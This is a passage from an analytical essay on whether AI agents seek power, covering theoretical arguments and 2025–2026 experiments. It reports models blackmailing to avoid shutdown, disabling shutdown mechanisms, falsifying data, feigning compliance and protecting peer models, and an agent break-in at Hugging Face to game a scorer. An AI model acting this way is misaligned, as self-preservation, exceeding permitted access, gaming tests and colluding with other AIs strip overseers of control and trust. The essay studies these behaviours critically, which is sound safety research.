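In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors object that a deal with an AI may last only until the AI can take over. The deal could fail well before then, because Salib and Goldstein's result holds only if neither side knows when the trading will end. If humans know the AI will attack in a certain year, they have a reason to attack the year before, which gives the AI a reason to attack earlier still.

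Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI able to take over might still prefer not to. For a takeover to be worthwhile, the AI would have to win quickly and with few losses, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted. It would also lose human labour, which could be useful even if the AI were better at everything. Suppose an hour on the AI's computers can produce 100 designs or maintain ten servers, while a human hour can produce one design or maintain two servers. To maintain two servers itself, the AI would give up 20 designs, so it gains by hiring a human to do the work for less than those designs are worth.

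So the AI does better by trading with humans than by ignoring them, but it might do better still by taking their resources. If the electricity and land that support one hour of human work could run the AI's computers for more than 12 minutes, the AI could maintain the two servers itself with time left over. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this exception but suggest that a very capable AI might remove the shortage of resources, for example by helping build fusion reactors.

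They also reply that refusing to grant AIs rights would not make people safer. Humans can control a weak AI without a deal, and an overwhelmingly strong one would ignore a deal. They expect an AI between these extremes to come into conflict with humans immediately if it has no rights, so at worst a deal would delay the conflict. They concede that the delay could be disastrous if the AI used its earnings to become unbeatable, and they suggest withdrawing the rights of any AI that uses its wealth to become more dangerous. Goldstein would also limit how fast AI capabilities grow. But the claim that conflict would otherwise be immediate depends on the payoffs in their model. By Shulman's comparison, an AI with modest demands and a small chance of winning might cooperate in return for much less than full legal rights.

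Even a lasting deal would not by itself stop agents from gathering power, because each side's share depends on how well it could fight. In Fearon's example, a player that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent raises its possible share of a settlement from $30–$70 to $40–$80. If its rival does the same, neither gets a better deal and both have paid for weapons. Powell adds that states may go to war when defending against a threat indefinitely would take more resources than eliminating it. If two sides split $100 equally and war is worth $30 to each, peace becomes worse than war once each spends more than $20 on defence. An agreement to prevent a race would have to limit what each side builds as well as divide what they already have.

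## Why having goals may not produce a drive for power

Several philosophers question whether an agent with goals has a reason to want power, a premise that those who expect agents to hold back or bargain mostly accept. These philosophers agree that power is useful for many goals, but doubt that an agent will seek it just because it is useful, let alone seek enough to overpower humanity. Much of their criticism concerns a theorem that appears to prove that most goals lead to power-seeking.

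### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how an agent would best act if we don't know its goal. Their agent moves between states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They define a state's power as the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose between two others, such as playing chess and proving theorems. The reward for each final state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutting down is worth 1/2 on average. Staying on lets the agent take the better of two states, which is worth 2/3 on average. Staying on therefore gives the agent more power.

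Staying on is also more likely to be the best choice. Each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and staying on leads to two of them, so it is best for two thirds of reward functions. If staying on led to nine final states instead of two, it would be best for 90 per cent.

The result can hold even when some numbers are likelier than others. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only two of them. Turner and colleagues extend this counting to larger environments, where one action may offer a copy of every option that another offers, plus some others. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the other. They conclude that an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will usually do best to avoid shutdown, if shutdown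 is a single state it can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem counts reward functions without weighting them by how likely developers are to choose each one. A developer who rewards an agent for shutting down has chosen one of the minority that do not favor seeking power, and an optimal agent will then shut down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proof also covers only agents that act optimally in a finite environment they can fully observe.

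Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that similar counting works without optimal behaviour, for any decision-making procedure that someone could redirect from death to survival by changing its settings. One of their examples is a program with settings from 1 to 6 that chooses death at 1 and survival at every other number. The theorem does not cover a program that chooses death at every setting. They speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect, which would strengthen the tendency. However, the theorem still counts settings, and developers do not choose settings at random.

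A trained system may also pursue a goal other than its reward, as Salib's metal-bending AI does. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post about the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought its narrow technical claims were correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. The theorem's counting argument could still apply to the goals that systems end up with, but only if training produced a wide enough range of them.

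Also, power in this theorem means an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, and an agent may gain power without reducing anyone else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents.

The small tree gives a rough idea of how much danger an agent would accept to stay on. Suppose that staying on carries a 25 per cent risk of a result worth 0, perhaps because the engineers retaliate. Staying on is then best for only half of reward functions, instead of two thirds. With nine final states to choose from, the risk has to reach 44 per cent before staying on stops being best for most reward functions. More options make an agent willing to accept more danger, but a substantial risk of failure can still cancel the tendency to stay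 on.

### From useful to worth pursuing

An agent may not pursue power even if power would raise its chances of reaching its goal. Another agent may pursue some power, but not so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue that much power "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", and argues that the case for existential risk depends on it.

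In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an everyday example of why an agent might not seek power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. Some people reply that a superintelligence would find power much easier to get. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so saying that seeking power would have few drawbacks already assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because greater ability can reduce the time and resources a task requires, whatever the agent wants.

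According to a common informal argument, developers will probably fail to give AIs exactly the goals they intend, and an AI misaligned in this way may want to disempower people. Thorstad replies that an AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or care so much about something else that getting more of it would outweigh that harm.

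He thinks the known failures of training fall well short of this, and that many of them involve very simple systems, such as the AI that collected useless keys. He informally tested GPT-4o by asking it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognize what a badly worded goal leaves out, but weaker evidence of how an AI would behave under threat, because the model had nothing to lose by refusing.

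In one objection to Turner's theorem, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and it can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. Suppose the small tree has eight Dreamland states and two others. If we count states as the theorem does, Dreamland contains the best state for 80 per cent of reward functions, so most agents should go there and stay. If that is true, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If an agent would instead see eight ways of counting sheep as much the same as being switched off, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

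This seems a good objection to the counting, but it does not affect Omohundro's original argument. The chess program has no use for Dreamland because it can't play chess there. But his argument starts with a particular goal, so it cannot show how common such goals will be.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's values shows what it could easily have become. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that does not show that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely. The example applies to AI only if training shapes values fairly reliably, which many people worried about AI doubt.

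Thorstad (2024) complains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that such theorems treat AIs as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to reasons against doing so. An intelligent agent could understand those reasons and not care about them. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue this, but says that an argument is needed and the theorems do not supply one.

### Randomly chosen desires

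Gallow grants that we might know nothing about what a superintelligence wants, and treats its desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each action. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve itself first, because that would delay the delivery.

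Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards unchanged desires, arguing that a rational agent need not tend to preserve its goals.

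A bias of this kind can be small. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or an even gamble between C and D. If the utility of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the gamble is best about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent each for A and B. The gamble is best less often because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number.

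Two of these biases would often conflict in a bid for power. Success would give the agent more choices, but the attempt would leave a lot to chance. Gallow writes that he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that human intentions, training and technology will constrain the goals AIs get. Instrumental convergence could therefore be true of most possible goals but irrelevant to real AIs. They make the same criticism of Gallow's negative results, which also assume that goals are drawn at random. If developers mostly build agents to make money, for example, those agents may well want resources even though agents with random desires would not.

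### How much power is within reach

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the first position extends the range in every direction, almost any agent will choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get much the same result as if it had been destroyed.

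Most real choices open some options and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A shield would let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A lever would let it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it with the shield | Chance of getting it with the lever |
|---|---|---|
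| To avoid one bad outcome | 100 per cent | 83 per cent |
| To get one good outcome | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |

Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. An agent that is happy with most futures wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that wants something rare needs the ability to bring it about. One agent could seek power by making backups, and another by trying to control its rivals.

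This difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It could then do everything the shield and the lever do, and more. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a lot by seeking it. In a world with many strong agents, no agent can expect to gain that much power. Seeking it is also risky and rules out other things, such as a quiet life. Instrumental convergence may therefore predict very little in such a world.

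Competition can also make agents want to weaken each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and will not defer, each can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others. His analysis suggests that the incentive to do so is greatest in a contest that one agent could win outright, because the winner would gain near-absolute power and the others could lose most of their options.

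### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith describes three sets of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that its developers did not intend. The AI has to make plans, carry them out consistently and consider going rogue as an option. It has to care about the results of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and use it. It also has to judge going rogue to be better than its other options.

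That last condition depends on how much the AI likes its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use, and how bad failure would be. Shulman's comparison of cooperating and attacking left out the AI's dislike of the methods. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system, with a 50 per cent chance of escaping with $10 million to a life on the run.

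Suppose she values her honest job at 45, the money at 100 and failure at 0, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of success. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the theft has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 = 40, so she stays honest. Without her scruples, the expected value would be 50, and she would steal. If her chance of success rose to 95 per cent, the expected value would be 76 even with her scruples, and she would steal.

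Carlsmith argues that classic discussions of AI risk focus on an AI that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little risk of failure and can probably find a method it does not object to, so even a weak desire for power might be enough to motivate a takeover. An AI without that advantage needs a stronger motive. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that plan and care about results, because such AIs are useful, but thinks it much less clear that going rogue will be the AIs' best option.

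### Agents that would not seek power

An agent may not look far enough ahead for gaining power to be worthwhile. The chess program in the earlier example copied itself because it had 10,000 games to protect and a 30 per cent chance of being shut down. If it cared only about its next 1,000 games, doing nothing would be worth 700 games, while copying would be worth only 500 because it would still use up the other 500. The program would copy itself only if it cared about more than 1,667 games.

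Carlsmith makes the same point with a coding task due in ten minutes, which leaves no time to hack into more computers. Many useful tasks are short, but people will also want AIs to do long ones, such as managing a company's growth for five years. An AI could also develop long-term concerns that nobody intended, for instance by interpreting "harmlessness" as a duty to prevent harm in the distant future.

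An agent with a bounded goal, such as delivering one quart of milk, may soon achieve it. That protects people only if the agent can be satisfied that it has finished. Bostrom describes an AI that has made the 32 paper clips it was meant to make but is never certain of it, so it could keep gathering resources to check. An agent that stopped once it was 99 per cent sure it had finished would have no further use for power.

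Designers could also try to make an agent indifferent to shutdown. Suppose they credit the chess program with all 10,000 games whenever the engineers switch it off. Doing nothing would then be worth 10,000 games, however likely shutdown was, and copying itself would be worth 9,500, so the program would not do it. But it would also have no reason to keep the off switch working. If the credit did not cover attacks by rival AIs, the program would still have a reason to arm itself against them.

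The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. Such an agent could still prefer more games to fewer when the shutdown date is the same. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between playing 1,000 games before a shutdown on Monday and 2,000 before one on Tuesday, it would prefer the Monday shutdown if offered 1,001 games before it. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so it would not use up resources to bring the shutdown forward or put it off.

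An expected-utility maximizer cannot have gaps like these in its preferences, so on Omohundro's account the agent would have a reason to fill them. Tarsney assumes expected-utility maximization in his model, but is sceptical of the argument that any well-optimized agent must become an expected-utility maximizer, and cites criticism of it by Thornley and others. An agent with gaps can often avoid sure losses by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. But if it treated destruction by a rival like any other shutdown, it would not defend itself, and a more aggressive AI could easily eliminate it.

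An agent's goal might instead include accepting correction, so that it gives low utility to any future in which it resisted its developers. Carlsmith notes that such an agent cannot be averse to all power, because an AI that runs a company has to seek some kinds. Developers have to make it avoid only the kinds they do not intend. Even then, an obedient AI could join a race for power if its developers told it to outgrow a competitor's AI.

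### Armstrong's objection

Some of these agents might not stay safe as they improved themselves. Omohundro expected that almost any system would become an expected-utility maximizer as it corrected its wasteful faults. Stuart Armstrong has objected that a system could have good reasons not to become one.

A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose a system cares about chess, honesty and several other things it cannot define precisely. If it wrote a utility function and left one of them out, it could lose that value permanently. The less it understood itself, the more reason it would have to leave its decision-making alone.

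Like Bostrom, Armstrong thinks that an agent may have little reason to fix inconsistencies that rarely hurt it. He points out that people are not expected-utility maximizers, yet they rarely lose money to the same trick again and again. Agents might even agree to remain less than perfectly rational to get on with one another.

Armstrong accepts that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives, but not that this is very likely. He also concedes that the pressure to become more rational is strongest in a competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit any weakness. His objection is therefore weakest when AIs are racing each other for power.

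### When a few power-seekers are enough

Defenders of the argument for power-seeking can reply that a bias toward seeking power is enough to cause concern. Tarsney writes that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but neither his results nor Turner's theorem gives a 50 per cent chance that a real AI would try to take over. They show that agents with unknown goals would often prefer more options when they give up nothing to get them. The bias becomes much more worrying if the agent could gain near-absolute power with little risk.

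Defenders can also point out that only one agent needs to seek power. If each of 100 AIs has an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If all 100 are copies that would make the same choice, the chance is still 2 per cent, but if one seeks power, they all do. Carlsmith adds that an AI may need help from others to succeed, and an AI from another company may refuse, so a lone power-seeker could fail to take over. It could still start a race, because in the Hold and Grow game, an agent that knows its rival will grow has to grow too.

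A third reply is that competition favours power-seekers even if they are rare at first. Suppose they control 1 per cent of the resources held by AIs and increase their holdings by 20 per cent a year, while other AIs increase theirs by 10 per cent. The power-seekers would control half of the total after about 53 years. If their holdings grew by 50 per cent a year instead, it would take about 15 years.

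People can change this result by choosing which AIs to keep. If power-seekers' holdings grew by 20 per cent a year, but developers shut down enough power-seekers to remove 10 per cent of those holdings each year, net growth would be only 8 per cent and the power-seekers' share would shrink. If developers shut down only half as many, net growth would be 14 per cent and the share would grow. Bales and colleagues expect competition between companies and between governments to encourage fast progress with too little attention to safety, which could make power-seekers harder to catch.

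Training might also produce AIs that hide their power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers may not be able to prevent power-seeking just by penalizing it when they see it. Power often helps an AI achieve useful results that developers reward, so they could end up rewarding AIs for seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely.

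But competition need not favour AIs that want power for themselves. A company may prefer an AI that wins customers and computers for its owners and gives up control when they ask. That would still concentrate power, but the owners would hold it. Bales and colleagues mention that people might also give AIs power-seeking goals on purpose, in which case the danger would not depend on instrumental convergence.

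## Whether current AI systems protect themselves and mistrust one another

The agents in the argument so far are idealized. The closest real systems are language models with tools that let them read email, run programs or move files. Since 2025 researchers have threatened such models with shutdown, asked them to help shut down other models, and had them play games in which they could attack each other. These experiments test whether real systems resist being stopped and treat humans and other AIs as threats, as the first two assumptions predict.

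### Blackmail and maths problems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional company emails. Claude could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had put both the shutdown plan and the blackmail material in the emails, so the experiment shows that a model can use blackmail to try to avoid being shut down, but not how often one would do so in ordinary work.

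Schlatter and colleagues, of the AI safety group Palisade Research, ran a simpler test. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

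Nobody had told the models to put shutdown ahead of the maths, so they may have been trying to finish the job. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and disappeared in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task only reduced its resistance to 67 per cent. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

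*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the task involved no significant harm and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown. These are good objections to inferring from the experiment that future AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The first assumption is much weaker, requiring only that a system with something left to do has a reason to stay on.

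### Unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models had misunderstood what Palisade wanted. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown message, with no advance warning | 7 per cent |
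| An advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84 per cent |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100 per cent |
| The same, plus news that a newer model would replace it and its machine would be wiped | 100 per cent |
| A shutdown message only after it had finished the maths | 100 per cent |

Any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, so the 93 per cent failure rate in the top row includes runs in which Gemini only tried to hand in its answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions.

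Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it often misread the situation. Without a warning, a third of the runs in which it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With a warning, it failed much less often, but 89 per cent of the failures included such reasoning. One of the researchers compares the model to someone in an escape room who hears a voice announce that taking the next key will end the game.

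Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test is poorly suited to detecting a wish to survive. But Omohundro's argument does not depend on such a wish. His chess program stays on because it can't play chess while it is off, and Gemini similarly resisted shutdown while it had maths left to do and complied once it had finished. A reader of the post made much the same point, adding that an AI that works out afresh for each new task that it needs to stay on is about as dangerous as one with a lasting desire to survive. One of the researchers replied that an AI that takes its goals from instructions is much safer, because the instructions can also put shutdown first. Such instructions worked for the three models the researchers tested, which did not include Grok 4.

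Another reader raised a result that is harder to explain by unclear instructions. Anthropic had rerun its blackmail test without giving the models an explicit goal, and with an email saying that the replacement system had exactly the same priorities and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, although an agent that cared only about its work should have welcomed the replacement. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others doubted the email, and one wrote that its claim about the replacement "cannot be verified". Salib expects an agent to have the same doubt about its own successor and so hold back from improving itself, but in this test the doubt led to blackmail. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion that the situation was a set-up.

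### How often agents resist

Tests in 2026 varied the situation to find out what drives the behaviour. *SurvAIval* (2026) covers 15 agents from six developers, in episodes designed to give the agent something to lose. In 26 per cent of episodes, the agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome specified in the test. That outcome did not happen in 70 per cent of those episodes, or about 18 per cent of all episodes.

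Changing what the agent stood to lose had the largest effect. When the threat was restriction instead of deletion, the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. This was also the only change that made agents resist less while citing their own fate, whereas four other changes reduced resistance for which they cited the task. Agents may therefore have two motives for resisting, although the reasons they give may not be the real ones. They resisted most often, in 69 per cent of episodes, when the decision was about giving up access or computing power, which are useful for almost any goal.

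Agents under less pressure rarely scheme. Elstner summarizes experiments in four realistic settings, where agents covertly misbehaved at rates close to zero. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which did so 3 per cent of the time in one setting. There it noticed that deleting it was the cheapest way to cut a budget, and falsified the data. Adding a passage from the instructions of a commercial AI browser raised the rate to 59 per cent. Removing the threat of deletion brought it back to 3 per cent, as one would expect if the agent were protecting itself.

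Other results from the same experiments look less like calculation. Removing one file-editing tool cut the rate from 59 to 7 per cent, but removing every tool raised it to 63 per cent. Telling the agent that the user would check the spreadsheet later sometimes increased falsification, apparently because it alerted the agent to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. A higher risk of discovery should have made the agent more cautious, as it does in the chess program's calculation.

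Google DeepMind found little scheming in its own models. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) hid opportunities to scheme among coding tasks in Google's own research code. Gemini models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to pursue goals independently or gave them a hidden goal. *Gram* (2026) reports misbehaviour in 2 to 3 per cent of runs across 17 simulated jobs that gave the models a reason for sabotage, and attributes many of these cases to overeager role-playing and goal-seeking.

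These rates may be too low, because resistance can be hard to see. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases in *SurvAIval*, the agent appeared to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests seven models on software tasks, acknowledges that it would also score an agent as fully compliant if the agent manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

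### Models that protect other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found models protecting each other, whereas the argument for a race assumes that an AI will see other AIs as possible enemies. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes the experiment. At a fictional company, a model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held its files. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompt didn't ask the model to prevent the shutdown, but the model could read about how well the two had worked together.

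All eight models protected their peers in some runs, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the peer's files to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing tasks that would shut down a peer, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, though less often.

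Having a peer also made models more protective of themselves. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials when a peer was present and 1 per cent when it was alone. In one run of the same experiment, a reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for staying on was that its peer would otherwise have no partner. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar effect in a separate experiment with four models. Mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

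Loyalty among AIs is probably not the explanation. *Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the experiment with five of the models and confirmed the main effect, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. It then tested four models with the peer replaced by a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected humans about as much as AIs, so they seem reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI.

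The effect also did not appear to grow with ability. Within one family of models, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline was uneven. In another model, total misbehaviour stayed about the same across successive stages of training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent), but the model copied files less often and more often pretended to comply while under observation.

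These results weaken the idea that AIs mistrust each other by default. They do not show how AIs would behave as rivals, because the peer in these experiments was not competing with the model for anything. They also make one safeguard that Turchin and Denkenberger mention, creating many AIs that balance each other, look less reliable, since an AI that covers for other AIs is a poor check on them. If AIs side with each other, the threat in assumption 2 could come mainly from humans.

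### A security dilemma between copies

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) pitted two agents running on the same model against each other. In each round, both agents chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended after any round with an attack, or after ten rounds if neither agent attacked, but the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. They could not read each other's reasoning or, in the basic version, send each other messages.

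Three variations each changed one thing. One added a third agent, one told the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, and one let them post non-binding public messages. Each of four models played every version 20 times, for 80 games per version and 320 in all. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The rates for individual models follow from the averages and differences that Chupilkin reports.

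| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first round, before either agent had learned anything about the other. GPT-5 wrote in one game that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Sonnet preferred to test whether the other agent would cooperate, and later described an attack as giving up a series of good results for a single better one.

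Part of the increase with three agents occurs simply because there is one more agent that could attack. If each agent had attacked as often as in the basic game, the average would have risen from 65 to about 71 per cent. Most of the other ten points come from Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game but attacked in six of 20 games with three agents. The evidence that a third agent made the models more fearful therefore depends heavily on those six games.

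Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace through trade works only if neither side knows when the trading will stop. In the games with a known end, several models reasoned back from the tenth round to the first, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round.

Messages made peace more likely for three of the models, with effects ranging from small to large, while Sonnet had no attacks to prevent. In one game GPT-5 proposed that either side should announce an attack one round ahead, which would remove the fear of surprise. In another it answered a peaceful proposal by announcing an immediate attack. Messages did not protect an agent that held back when the other attacked, and in games with messages 27 of the 34 attacks were by one agent alone, compared with 25 of 52 in the basic game.

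Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private reasoning by type. In the basic game, 28 per cent of entries were about precaution or striking first, and 51 per cent were about cooperating while the end of the game was unknown. The 28 per cent figure understates how much the agents thought about striking first, because a peaceful game produced 20 entries and a game with a first-round attack produced only two.

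The study's main limit is its prompt, which told each agent that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing. Peace came second, a mutual attack third, and doing nothing under attack last. Taken alone, each round is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent can gain by attacking even if it trusts its rival. The experiment therefore tests how models reason about stakes they are given, not whether they would mistrust each other spontaneously. If the prompt ranked peace above a lone attack, the game would be a stag hunt, and an agent that still attacked would be acting out of fear, since peace would be its best outcome.

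### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated a much more complex conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that it was an accident.

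No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models also announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, so their opponents would often have been right to doubt these announcements.

Deadlines had a large effect. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning three quarters. Payne describes one model that was passive when it had time but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. This resembles the fifth assumption of the argument for racing, that waiting becomes dangerous because rivals are about to pull ahead.

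However, the hostility was part of the simulation's setup, as it was in Chupilkin's prompt. The models were playing leaders in a crisis, some scenarios were about fear of a first strike, and every game produced a winner. A model that treats a crisis as a contest has little reason to back down. It may also be drawing on the large body of Cold War history and fiction in which leaders refuse to back down.

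### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a real incident in July 2026, agents had no such script. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' motives on behalf of the evaluator METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

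Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they still tried to get a passing score. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As instrumental convergence predicts, the agents sought access because it would help them achieve a goal, which here was only to pass a test.

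The agents showed little sign of protecting themselves. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, or ended their own runs early, to gather information for the others. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes this as altruism towards peers. But these agents often gave up little. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left, and told one that it had already spoiled its own chances and so had no score to lose. An agent in that position has good reason to end its run if it wants the group to succeed.

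The agents also trusted each other quickly. More than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. They had little reason for conflict, because they were all trying to beat the same scorer and one internal model did most of the work. AIs with competing goals might treat each other very differently.

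Fear of humans does not seem to have played much part either. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An agent worried about being switched off would have had more reason to hide from the people who could switch it off. Cotra fears that somewhat more ambitious agents would try to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, which would be self-preservation in the full sense.

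The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. Their work did not cover whether the agents they were investigating would have done something worse under other circumstances.

### Telling self-preservation from imitation

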